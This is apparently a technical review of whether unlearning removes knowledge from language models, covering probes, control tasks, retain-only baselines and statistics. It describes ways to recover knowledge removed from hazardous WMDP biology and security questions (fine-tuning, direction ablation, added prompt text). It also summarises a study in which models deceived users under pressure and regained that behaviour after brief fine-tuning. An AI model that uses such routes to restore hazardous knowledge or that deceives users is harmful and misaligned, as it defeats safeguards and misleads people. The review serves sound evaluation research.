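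Ataee and Triantafillou found a similar case with gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B. Fine-tuning on forget-set documents raised the model's accuracy on the forgotten subjects by 16.5 points, but its general accuracy rose even more, from 26.3% to 54.5%. GradDiff had left Zephyr-7B in almost the same condition, with 25.6% general accuracy, yet the same fine-tuning raised its score on the forgotten subjects by only 0.3 points. Test scores before fine-tuning therefore did not predict which model would recover. With RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, recovery occurred without a rise in general accuracy, which stayed at about 65% while biology accuracy rose from 32.9% to 69.4%.

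Recovery through repair is still a concern, because the GradDiff model answered 54.1% of the biology questions after training only on mathematics and so must have kept much of what it needed to answer them. But repair makes a probe's prediction harder to interpret. A probe may score poorly on a collapsed model because the model no longer processes questions properly, and the later gain may depend on whether fine-tuning fixes that. An experiment that mixes collapsed and working models could find a strong relationship between probe scores and recovery that mostly reflects general damage. Reporting general accuracy before and after fine-tuning lets experimenters identify these cases and analyse them separately.

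### Right letters and wrong reasons

Multiple-choice scores can also overstate recovery, because they ignore what the model would write if asked to explain its answers. The NPO model in the table produced incoherent text whatever the prompt, so it would have been no help to someone asking about biology, yet its biology score rose from 26.8% to 49.3%. A new preference for one letter couldn't explain such a large rise if the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. Some information about the answers, or about how plausible the options sounded, was affecting the scores.

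The researcher who ran the mathematics experiment also tested direction ablation, which removes one direction from the hidden states while the model is running and doesn't require fine-tuning. It raised the biology score from 28.0% to 53.9% for the RMU model and from 34.3% to 57.9% for RMU with ILU. The researcher then had the models write out their reasoning for a small sample of the questions whose answers had changed. The reasoning supported the correct answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. In another 23% and 10%, respectively, the model chose the right letter but its text didn't support the choice. The remaining responses were incoherent or contradicted the answer.

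As a baseline, the reasoning supported the answer in only 63% and 60% of cases on questions that the two models had answered correctly both before and after the intervention. Unlearning had made both models worse at explaining even their correct answers, so the 40% and 47% partly reflect that damage. A smaller check after the mathematics fine-tuning showed a similar pattern, although the researcher knew which condition each response came from.

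The choice of outcome depends on what the prediction is for. Multiple-choice accuracy suits a probe that predicts answer letters, and it is easy to measure for many models. But a developer who wants to know whether a model could again explain hazardous biology has to score its written answers, and a probe that predicts multiple-choice accuracy well may be much worse at predicting those scores.

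## Are forgotten answers still linearly decodable?

Researchers have trained linear probes on unlearned language models since early 2024, and the results vary widely by unlearning method. In some models, probes decode the forgotten answers about as well as before unlearning, while in others they do little better than guessing.

### Training on altered text and random labels

Lynch and colleagues examined "Who's Harry Potter", a model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic content replaced the names and details specific to the Harry Potter books. This teaches the model to write different words but does not directly constrain its hidden states.

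Lynch and colleagues' probes were about equally accurate on the unlearned and original models for the easy trivia questions, and slightly less accurate on the unlearned model for the hard ones. In both cases, the probes were more accurate than the original model's own answers. Contrast-consistent search, which trains without correct answers, also gave similar results for the two models on the easy questions. On the hard questions, it was barely as accurate as the models' own answers.

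These results show that training on altered text left the answers readable, but they are a weak test of hidden knowledge. The model could still answer many of the questions, and a probe should find answers that a model gives by itself. When Gandikota and colleagues gave the questions four options instead of two, the "Who's Harry Potter" model scored 58.6% and the original model scored 66.4%.

The probes were also more accurate than the original model's answers, which is more surprising. Lynch and colleagues conclude that a probe can find Harry Potter knowledge even where the model answers wrongly. However, the probes were trained on labelled questions from the same set, all written with GPT-4, so they may have learned something about how GPT-4's wrong answers differ from its right ones.

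The same study also tested recovery by fine-tuning "Who's Harry Potter" on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the text of the books. This brought the model's score on its makers' own measure close to the original model's starting score, though the original still scored higher when it was given the same fine-tuning. A probe could read the answers in the unlearned model, and its score recovered, but one model isn't enough to tell whether unlearned models with higher probe scores recover more.

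Zhang, Choshen and Andreas used 21 two-choice tasks, including science questions, commonsense reasoning and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each task, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the right answers and then on answers picked at random. Their truth probe read the fifth-last layer, because accuracy was similar at all but the earliest and latest layers. They compared the probe's accuracy before any fine-tuning, after training on right answers and after training on random ones, and found that the random training made little difference.

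On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model still got 86% of new questions right after training on random answers, so it hadn't forgotten the skill and the probe's success is unremarkable. But on entailment tasks, the model's answers to new questions became close to random, and the probe still worked. Compared with the Harry Potter result, this is much better evidence that a model can fail at the output while its hidden states still separate right answers from wrong ones.

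Entailment is a skill, though, and a probe may be able to learn some of it. With up to 1,000 labelled examples, the probe could find a rule that works on the model's representation of the two sentences even if the model no longer computes the answer. This is less of a worry with isolated facts, because a probe couldn't learn where a particular author was born from other authors' biographies, however many it was trained on.

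### Changing different parts of the network

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to name the wrong sport for selected athletes. They kept the training the same but varied which weights it could change. One version changed only the parts of the network that causal tracing identified as having the most direct effect on the output. Another changed only the layers where the model looks up an athlete's sport and adds it to the hidden state, before later layers turn it into an answer.

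At each layer, Guo and colleagues trained one probe for each of three sports, using only athletes whose sport the model was meant to keep. They then applied the probes to the edited athletes and took the sport with the highest score as the prediction. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes identified the athlete's real sport almost 100% of the time at their best early layer. The models still retrieved the old fact and replaced it in later layers. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes identified the real sport less often than after any other kind of edit. Their accuracy mostly declined from layer to layer until it reached zero, because they decoded the new, false sport instead. Each set had only 16 or 64 edited athletes, but accuracy near 100% is far too high to be chance.

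Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The edits that left answers most decodable by probes were also the easiest to reverse, though this compares only a few kinds of edit, averaged over three models. The low probe scores after edits to the lookup layers were partly due to how Guo and colleagues had located those layers, which was by finding where probe accuracy rose fastest in the unedited models, but the relearning result doesn't have this problem.

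### RMU and other methods that change hidden states

A later version of the WMDP paper replaced CUT with RMU. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on computer security. On Yi-34B, it lowered biology accuracy from 75.3% to 30.7%. To test whether RMU had removed the answers or only stopped the models from outputting them, Li and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to predict the correct letter, using half the questions for training and half for testing. The probes scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, for both subjects and for models of different sizes.

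Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially, but elsewhere in the paper they note that it changes the weights of only three layers and so may obscure knowledge more than remove it. The return of the biology answers after fine-tuning on school mathematics supports the more cautious view. Below the three changed layers, the hidden states are identical to those in the original model, so a low probe score there has nothing to do with unlearning, and only the probes from the changed layers upwards test what RMU did.

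The small excess over 25% may come from a minority of questions on which RMU had less effect. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found that Zephyr-7B with RMU answered only 37% of the biology questions with one of the four letters, and got 39% of those right. On the remaining questions, its highest-scoring letter was right only 25% of the time. Averaging the two groups gives about 30%. A probe's accuracy across all the questions could also combine a real signal on some with none on the rest. Testing the probe on the two groups separately would check this.

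Some WMDP questions are also easy to guess. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that the correct option was the longest of the four in 52% of the computer security questions on which an attack had raised an unlearned model's accuracy, compared with 14% of the other questions. A hidden state at the end of the prompt could easily encode which option is longest. A letter probe or a fine-tuned model that learned to use this cue could get some questions right without any security knowledge. The WMDP probe studies didn't control for it.

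Gandikota and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' procedure on Zephyr-7B with three methods: RMU, their own method ELM, and RepNoise (representation noising). The probes did poorly at every layer for RMU and ELM. RepNoise, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail, trains the model's hidden states for harmful text to resemble random noise. The probes could still decode some answers from the RepNoise model, especially on computer security. That model had also forgotten less. It answered 37.7% of the security questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the original model and 27.3% for the RMU model, so the probe results mostly matched its output.

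The norms of the hidden states differed too. RepNoise barely changed them on forget-set text. RMU made them abnormal from the early layers through the last. ELM also made them abnormal in the early layers, but they returned to normal by the middle of the network. So ELM and RMU changed the model in different ways, even though their probe scores were similar.

### The same question with other text around it

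Jang and colleagues then showed that ELM's low probe scores depend on the prompt. They trained probes at different layers of the original Zephyr-7B and of versions unlearned with RMU and ELM, using the WMDP biology questions both as written and with irrelevant text added. The probes found no meaningful signal in the RMU model in either case. With the added text, however, the answers became linearly decodable from the ELM model's activations, and the model's own accuracy rose from about 30% to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5% on the unaltered questions, so the added text restored about three quarters of the accuracy that ELM had removed. ELM versions of Mistral-7B and two Llama 3 models also recovered to between 47% and 59% with the added text.

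Probe scores on the plain questions had not indicated that ELM would be easier to reverse than RMU. A probe score depends on both the model and the prompts used to collect its hidden states, so a low score on one set of prompts may not hold for another. ELM may have changed the model's processing only for text that resembles its forget set, and the added text may have made the questions different enough to avoid that change. Jang and colleagues do not determine the cause.

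The added text raised the model's output accuracy as well as the probe's, so anyone who tried it would have discovered the problem without a probe. The probe results show that the answers were present inside the network and weren't just lucky guesses. To catch such cases in advance, a developer could collect hidden states under many prompts, but reporting only the highest score would increase the risk of a false positive, as it does when choosing the best of many layers.

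### NPO, GradDiff and tamper-resistant methods

There is much less linear-probe evidence for NPO and GradDiff, although both are among the most common unlearning methods. Jang and colleagues included GradDiff in their prompt tests, along with TAR, which trains the model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks, but they measured only the models' answers. With TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's biology accuracy rose from 27.8% to at most about 31% under the changed prompts. Both methods had also damaged the models' general ability, which may explain part of their resistance.

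The closest evidence on NPO and GradDiff comes from *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, which used generative probes (decoders trained to produce text from hidden states). It applied GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two other methods to Llama-2-7B on the news half of MUSE. The unlearned models reproduced almost none of the articles word for word, but the probes recovered a significant amount of the exact text from the hidden states of several layers. On WMDP biology with Zephyr-7B, a language model graded how much hazardous knowledge each response contained. Responses from the GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO models scored close to zero, but text decoded from their hidden states still contained substantial forgotten content. On TOFU, almost every method also leaked more through the hidden states than through the output.

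These findings suggest that NPO and GradDiff leave much of the knowledge in place, but they don't show that it is linearly decodable. A decoder that writes text can combine the numbers in a hidden state in ways a linear probe can't. It may also add plausible details that the hidden state doesn't contain, which is a bigger concern for general biology than for the exact wording of a news article.

Another experiment used probes after unlearning a behaviour instead of facts. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models not to state falsehoods under pressure, for example when told to please a user who holds a mistaken belief. The share of deceptive answers fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%. Probes showed that the models still represented the context that used to trigger the deception, but this doesn't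 show that the deceptive behaviour survived, because the prompt contains that context and the method trains the model to keep representing it. The relearning test is more informative. Ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers could restore most of the deceptive behaviour.

### The results by method

Most of these studies plot probe accuracies, so the table describes many results in words. "Never-trained model" means a retain-only model or, for a skill, a model that never learned it.

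| Method | Study | Model and data | What the probe predicted | Result | Missing controls and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text | Lynch and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Harry Potter trivia | A or B, every layer | Equal to the original on easy questions, slightly lower on hard ones | No control task or never-trained model |
| Random labels | Zhang, Choshen and Andreas | Llama-2-7B, 21 tasks | Whether an answer is right, fifth-last layer | Largely unchanged | No control task or never-trained model |
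| Edits guided by causal tracing | Guo and colleagues | Three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, athletes | Real sport, every layer | Almost 100% at best in early layers | No control task or never-trained model |
| Edits to lookup layers | Guo and colleagues | As above | As above | Lowest of all the edits, falling to zero | As above, and probes helped to choose the layers |
| RMU | Li and colleagues | Models of different sizes, WMDP biology and security | Correct letter, every layer | Slightly above 25% | No control task, never-trained model or check on option length |
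| RMU | Jang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology | Correct answer, different layers | Nothing meaningful, with or without added text | No control task, never-trained model or check on option length |
| ELM | Gandikota and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology and security | Correct letter, every layer | Close to 25% | No control task, never-trained model or check on option length |
| ELM | Jang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology | Correct answer, different layers | Readable once the prompt contains irrelevant text | No control task, never-trained model or check on option length |
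| RepNoise (tamper-resistant) | Gandikota and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology and security | Correct letter, every layer | Partly readable, mainly on security | No control task, never-trained model or check on option length |
| GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO | *Do LLMs Really Forget?* | Llama-2-7B on MUSE news, Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology | Free text, from a generative probe | Substantial content behind near-zero output scores | Not a linear probe |
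| TAR (tamper-resistant) | Jang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WMDP biology | No probe, output only | Accuracy stays near chance | No reading of hidden states |
| Unlearned deception | Tang and Khanna | Two 32-billion-weight models | Whether the triggering context is present | Still readable | The prompt itself contains the context |

The linear-probe studies of forgotten facts and skills all lack two comparisons: a control task, in which the probe trains on random labels to show how much it can learn by itself, and a model never trained on the forgotten material. *Erased, but Not Gone* shows how useful the second comparison can be, although it used image classifiers. It applied seven unlearning methods to a small network, ResNet-18, and trained the same kind of linear probe on the unlearned networks, the original and a network retrained without the forgotten class. Several unlearned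 networks never predicted the forgotten class, but the probe still recognised it well. The retrained network's score shows how well a probe can do when no knowledge of the class has survived, so an unlearned network's score is evidence of survival only if it is clearly higher. One method, SCRUB, looked close to retraining by this test, though the paper warns that a linear probe can't fully establish that two networks match.

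### Outputs or hidden states?

The results appear at first to depend on what each method acts on. Training on altered text or random labels targets the model's output, and probes can still read the answers afterwards. They find almost nothing after RMU, which acts on hidden states. The results from generative probes also fit this pattern, since GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO all act on the probability of the model's output.

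ELM and RepNoise fit this pattern less well. ELM's training objective uses next-word probabilities, but it changes weights in the early layers, and its answers were unreadable until the prompt changed. RepNoise acts directly on hidden states, yet it changed them little and left some answers readable. How strongly a method disturbs the hidden states, and at which layers, therefore seems to matter more than whether its training objective involves them. The experiment on athletes supports this, because the same training left very different traces depending on which weights it could change.

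The studies also used probes for different tasks. For random labels, the probe classified a given answer as right or wrong. For RMU, it predicted the correct letter, so a low score might mean only that RMU had disrupted the model's comparison of the options while leaving enough information to recognise a correct answer. The difference between RMU and the output-based methods could therefore come partly from the choice of probe. Training truth probes on RMU models and letter probes on NPO models, with the same questions and prompts, would help separate the effect of the unlearning method from the effect of the probe task.

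## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself?

A linear probe's accuracy on new questions may come only partly from knowledge the model has kept. The rest may come from what the probe learned during its own training or from clues in the wording. To separate these sources, experimenters train the same probe again in a setting where the model's knowledge can't help it, and measure its accuracy there.

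### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known control comes from research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict the part of speech of each word from its hidden state, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always have tag 12 and "run" always tag 31. Nothing about the language connects a word to its random tag, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

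selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random tags, so its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have got most of its real-task score by memorising words. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the 71.2% control score shows that a linear probe also memorises a great deal. Forcing the linear probe to compress each hidden state into ten numbers before choosing a tag lowered its control accuracy from 71.2% to 64.0%, but lowered its real accuracy by only 0.2 points.

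Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut.

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the probe succeeds because the hidden states encode the property, but that inference is too strong for forgotten facts.

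### Random labels on unseen questions

Hewitt and Liang's control task works because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. They point out that control accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that appeared in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser that guesses the most common tag for any new word, and proposes a different control, the control function. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that the two methods largely favour the same probes for part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish. Despite that agreement, random labels are uninformative when every test item is new, because control accuracy then can't exceed chance.

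Probes on unlearned models are normally tested on questions they weren't trained on. Suppose an experimenter replaces the correct answer letters in WMDP's biology questions with random ones, trains a probe on most of the questions and tests it on the rest. Neither the text of a test question nor the training questions can help predict its random letter, so every probe will score about 25%, whether it has sixteen thousand weights or a billion. Selectivity is then just the probe's accuracy on the real answers minus chance, which the experimenter already knew.

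The control is still worth running because it can expose mistakes. In *Excess Separability*, a study of how to detect benchmark questions in a model's training data, Braun (2026) notes that a probe that beats chance on random labels points to a leak between training and test data. The control can also account for the luck of choosing the best of many layers, if the experimenter also chooses the best layer for the random labels.

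High selectivity on unseen questions shows that the probe didn't just memorise individual questions. It leaves two other explanations open:

- The probe may have learned some of the subject from its labelled examples, as it could with a skill such as entailment.
- The probe may have used cues in the answer options, such as their length. Random labels can't reveal this, because they break the link between the cue and the right answer as well.

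Testing a probe on random labels is more informative when the test questions share something with the training questions. In TOFU, an experimenter could assign each invented author a random genre and put questions about the same author in both the training and the test set. High accuracy on these random genres would then show that the probe recognises authors' names. If the experimenter instead puts all of an author's questions in the same set, the probe can't use the names to predict the genres, and its accuracy should drop to chance.

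### Models that never learned the answers

An experimenter can test both remaining explanations at once by training a fresh probe on the hidden states of a retain-only model, with the same questions, labels and layers. This probe can use the same cues and learn just as much about the subject from its labels, but the model never had the forgotten knowledge.

The clearest example comes from the image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. The researchers removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and trained each network's probe on pictures from all ten, with their original labels. The table gives the accuracy of the networks and the probes.

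| Network | Forgotten class, network's own answers | Forgotten class, probe | Other classes, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 49.4% | 85.2% |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0.0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 70.2% | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
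| POUR-P | 0.0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

The probe on the retrained network did far better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, even though the network had not been trained to recognise the forgotten class. A network that learns to tell trucks from ships and birds has to represent edges, shapes and backgrounds, and a probe trained on labelled pictures of aeroplanes can combine these into a rough aeroplane detector. The networks also started from weights trained on a different set of pictures with 100 classes. As the paper defines its measure, the probe's training pictures included the forgotten ones it was scored on, which may have raised every figure in that column.

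The 70.2% for SSD and POUR-D is 47% of the way from the retrained network's 45.1% to the original's 98.2%, so it doesn't mean that these networks kept 70% of what they knew. The 47% is itself only a rough guide, because accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to stored information. The paper also gives just one probe score for retraining, although networks retrained from different random starting points vary.

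In the same paper, the experimenters also tested relearning. They fine-tuned the networks on five pictures from the forgotten class and counted the epochs, or passes through the fine-tuning data, until accuracy on new pictures of that class reached 90%.

| Network | Probe score | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 45.1% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
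| SCRUB | 46.0% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 0 of 3 | Not reached | – |

SSD and POUR-D had higher probe scores than the retrained network and recovered sooner, as expected if the probe had found surviving knowledge. However, POUR-D needed about half as many epochs as SSD to recover, although their probe scores were the same, and Amnesiac scored higher than both but never recovered. SCRUB recovered fastest despite its low probe score, but its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero. A network that labelled every picture with the forgotten class would produce the same result, so SCRUB's fast recovery is weak evidence of stored knowledge. With so few methods and runs, comparing a probe score with the retrained network's score helps to interpret it but doesn't make it a reliable predictor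 of recovery.

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter procedure for models that take both pictures and text. The probe must be linear, and the people in its test questions must not appear in its training questions. The experimenter matches forget-set questions with control questions of the same type, mix of text and pictures, and answer frequency. The experimenter also runs random-label and retain-only baselines.

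Chen and colleagues' results show why a probe also needs to be tested on a model that has the knowledge. A score of 1 means that the probe recovered nothing. The model trained on the facts scored 0.993 at layer 16 and 0.996 at layer 24, while the retain-only model scored 0.984 and 0.993. The probe therefore recovered almost nothing from either model, and slightly less from the one trained on the facts. Chen and colleagues concluded that the probe distinguished poorly between models in this setting and left it out of their robustness ranking of measures.

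One reason may be that the training taught the model very little. It filled in 13.5% of the blanks in forget-set sentences correctly, compared with 12.5% for the retain-only model, and its multiple-choice scores were similarly close (38.8% and 36.7%). But it gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.50, twice the retain-only model's 0.25, so it had learned something the probe missed. Testing on new people may also have made some questions impossible for the probe, because the answers never appeared in its training data.

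For WMDP, a developer could train a retain-only model on data without any virology, but this would cost as much as training the original. A cheaper substitute is to use questions about events after the model's training data ended. Ye and colleagues' four-option classifier scored 53% on one such set, so accuracy can be far above 25% even when the model has no knowledge of the answers.

### Untrained networks and matched text

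A network with random weights is another model without the knowledge, and it needs no training. It still passes information about the words in its input from layer to layer, which a probe can use. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on it identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, less than a point below the results for ELMo's trained layers. A randomly initialised model is a weaker control than a retain-only model because it also lacks general knowledge and can't process a question properly. A probe may do better on the trained model only because that model can process English.

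In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) used an untrained network and several other controls in an audit for memorised text. Their probe predicts whether a model has memorised a passage, but doesn't recover the passage's contents or answer questions about it, so its scores aren't comparable with those of a probe for right answers.

They first collected passages that a model could reproduce, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, and wrote a paraphrase of each in a similar style that it could not. Where the licence has "Permission is hereby granted", the paraphrase has "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". Any probe can separate a single pair like this by its words, so Rupa and Andy tested whether the probe could classify a passage it had never seen. At each layer, the leave-one-out procedure is as follows:

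1. Put 24 different neutral openings in front of every passage and every paraphrase, and save the hidden state at the last token.
2. Set aside one passage and its paraphrase, and train a logistic regression to separate the remaining passages from their paraphrases.
3. Test it on the 24 versions of the missing passage and the 24 versions of its paraphrase.
4. Repeat this with each passage set aside in turn, and average the accuracies.

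Rupa and Andy compared the result with two baselines. For the shuffled-label baseline, they scrambled the training labels, which leaves the probe no real pattern to learn. For the paraphrase baseline, they wrote a second paraphrase of each passage and trained the probe to separate the first paraphrases from the second ones. The model hadn't memorised either version, so accuracy above 50% here comes from differences in the text. They defined the memorisation gap at each layer as

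gap = accuracy (memorised against paraphrase) − accuracy (first paraphrase against second)

and averaged it over all layers above the input embeddings. The average gap was +0.347 for Pythia-70M, a small open model with 70 million weights, +0.297 for Mistral-7B and +0.191 for GPT-2 Medium. In other words, the probe was 19 to 35 percentage points better at detecting memorised passages than at separating two paraphrases.

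Accuracy with shuffled labels was close to 50% for all three models, but the paraphrase baseline reached roughly 70% in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 80% in those of Mistral-7B. An experimenter using only the shuffled-label baseline would have attributed 20 or 30 points of accuracy to memorisation when they came from ordinary differences in wording.

Even the paraphrase baseline doesn't account for every source of the gap other than memorisation. On a fixed set of seven passages, Pythia-70M had an average gap of +0.323, and the same network with random weights had a gap of +0.188. The random network hasn't memorised anything, so nearly three fifths of the average gap must come from something else. The licence example suggests one possible source. The original grants permission, while both paraphrases refuse it (the second begins "Authorization is hereby withheld"), so comparing the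 paraphrases with each other can't measure how easily a probe tells granting from refusing.

Comparing layers helps separate the two effects. In the untrained network, the gap was largest at the first layer (+0.327) and fell to −0.042 at the sixth and last. In the trained network, it peaked at +0.643 at the fourth layer and was still +0.241 at the sixth. The evidence for memorisation is therefore much better in the deeper layers, and the average over all layers overstates it.

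Two further tests support the result but also show its limits. Rupa and Andy wrote 12 pairs of memorised and control continuations with the same opening and a similar mix of tokens. The probe's accuracy on held-out pairs was only 59% to 73% across Pythia-70M's layers, so close matching removed a good part of the signal. The main experiments used just five to eight passages per model. In a larger test with 30 passages from Pythia's known training data, the gap peaked at +0.413 and stayed between +0.36 and +0.46 when any one passage was left out. But 28 of those passages came from GitHub, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of text.

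### Existing unlearning methods under this audit

Rupa and Andy also applied their probe after unlearning. They trained a four-layer language model with about 810,000 weights until it always completed one secret sentence correctly. They then tried five published unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and "I don't know" training. All except gradient ascent reduced the probability of the secret to 0.0001 or less, yet the probe's accuracy was 1.000 after every method.

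This is weak evidence that unlearning leaves the memory intact, because the test could hardly have come out differently. The model had memorised only one sentence, so the probe could not be tested on a second one. A probe can then score 1.000 by detecting that particular sentence, whether or not the model remembers it. Rupa and Andy call the probe "saturated by construction" in a related experiment with eight secrets, each in a separate model.

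They also tested four of the methods on Pythia-70M with its naturally memorised passages. At the last layer, the probe scored 0.929 before unlearning. It scored the same after gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training, and 0.857 after RMU. The scores correspond to 13 and 12 right answers out of 14, so RMU's apparent effect is a single case. RMU also barely changed how well the model could recite the passages, so it is a poor test of whether a trace survives successful unlearning.

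The most convincing result comes from a version of the tiny model that had memorised nine secrets, which allows a proper leave-one-out test. Rupa and Andy trained a second model, the teacher, on the same openings but with a new random continuation each time, so it never memorised any of them. They then trained the first model to copy the teacher's next-token probabilities. The first model's probability for the secrets fell from 0.98 to below 0.0001, close to the teacher's, and its general performance hardly changed. But the probe still separated memorised openings from the others with 92.2% accuracy on the first model, compared with at most 66.1% on the teacher.

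The teacher serves as a retain-only model here. It was given the same openings, so their wording alone can't explain the 26-point difference. The copying made the model's output match that of a model without the secrets, but it left an internal trace that such a model lacks. But the trace shows which openings the model once memorised, and a model could keep it after losing the secrets themselves.

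The audit may not work on benchmarks such as TOFU, which add knowledge by fine-tuning. When Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a new secret, a probe trained on passages the model had memorised naturally scored 50% on the secret at almost every layer. With five new secrets, leave-one-out accuracy on the memorised ones was 51.4%, below a paraphrase-style baseline of 68.3%. Recently learned text apparently lacked the common pattern the probe had found in pretraining text.

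### Measuring surface cues directly

An experimenter without a retain-only model can estimate how well the answers can be predicted from wording alone by training a classifier on the text, without access to the unlearned model. If the classifier gets 35% of four-choice questions right, a probe score of 37% is weak evidence that the model still has the knowledge.

Braun developed a demanding version of this baseline for detecting benchmark questions in training data. His classifier combines the average of the input word vectors, short sequences of characters, simple measures such as length and the share of digits, and the probability an unrelated language model assigns to the text. Excess separability at a layer is the probe's accuracy there minus the classifier's.

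Earlier work that Braun reviews shows why such a baseline is needed. One activation probe seemed to detect text from a model's training data, scoring 69.8 where guessing would score 50. But the training texts were older than the comparison texts, so the probe could use differences in topic and style. On models whose makers had added some benchmark questions to the training data and withheld others, the same approach scored 54.0 and 51.9. The models and the number of repetitions also differed, so the date split may not explain the whole drop. A probe that has to tell a forget set from a retain set would have the same problem if the two sets differed in subject or date.

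Subtracting the baseline's accuracy can create a new error. Braun simulated activations that contained no trace of memorisation and checked for a positive excess, using a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time. The test gave false alarms in 3% of runs when the baseline classifier had 96 input features, 53% when it had 400, and 98.8% when it had 1,200. The larger classifiers had more features than they could learn to use from a few hundred examples, so their accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%, and the probe appeared to detect memorisation that the baseline had missed.

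Braun addresses this by comparing how accuracy changes from layer to layer, after correcting for the change that ordinary differences in text produce. On real models, the correction was uncertain. One result looked significant, with a *p*-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after accounting for that uncertainty, and none of his tests showed contamination. For a probe on an unlearned model, it is safer to report the surface classifier's accuracy next to the probe's, with error bars for both, than to treat the difference as an exact measure of hidden knowledge.

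### A worked example

Suppose a developer makes a model forget a set of invented authors and tests it with four-choice questions. The developer trains a probe on questions about some of the authors and tests it on 200 questions about others. The developer trains the same kind of probe on three models, and once more on the unlearned model with random labels.

| Probe | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
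| Unlearned model, random labels | 54 of 200 | 27% |
| Retain-only model | 82 of 200 | 41% |
| Unlearned model | 92 of 200 | 46% |
| Original model | 156 of 200 | 78% |

Selectivity is 46 − 27, or 19 points. The standard error of this difference is about 4.7 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer might conclude that unlearning left a good deal of knowledge in place, since the probe's accuracy is 37% of the way from the random-label score to the original model's score.

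A probe answers 41% of the questions correctly on the retain-only model, which was not trained on these authors. This may be because an author's name hints at a birthplace or because the wrong options are less plausible. Accuracy on the unlearned model is only 5 points higher, which is 14% of the gap between the retain-only and original models. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is also about 5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

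The developer can estimate the difference more precisely by comparing the two probes question by question, because both were tested on the same 200 questions. Suppose both were right on 70 questions, only the unlearned model's probe on 22, and only the retain-only model's on 12. The difference is still 5 points, but its standard error falls to about 2.9 points, which makes the result suggestive but not conclusive. The real uncertainty is larger because the questions cover only a few authors, and a probe that gets one question about an author right may also do well on the others about that author.

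A small difference also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Subtracting the retain-only score works only if the cues are as easy to read in the unlearned model as in the retain-only model. If unlearning damaged the model's processing of the questions, its probe might get only 30% from cues and another 16 points from surviving knowledge.

### Which findings rest on which control

Most of the findings about forgotten answers rest on a comparison with the original model or with chance. The table lists the comparison behind each finding and the main alternative explanation that the comparison does not rule out.

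| Finding | Comparison | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter answers stayed readable after training on altered text | Same probe on the original model | The probe learned how the question writer's wrong answers differ from the right ones |
| Skills stayed readable after training on random answers | Same probe before the random training | The probe learned the skill from its own examples |
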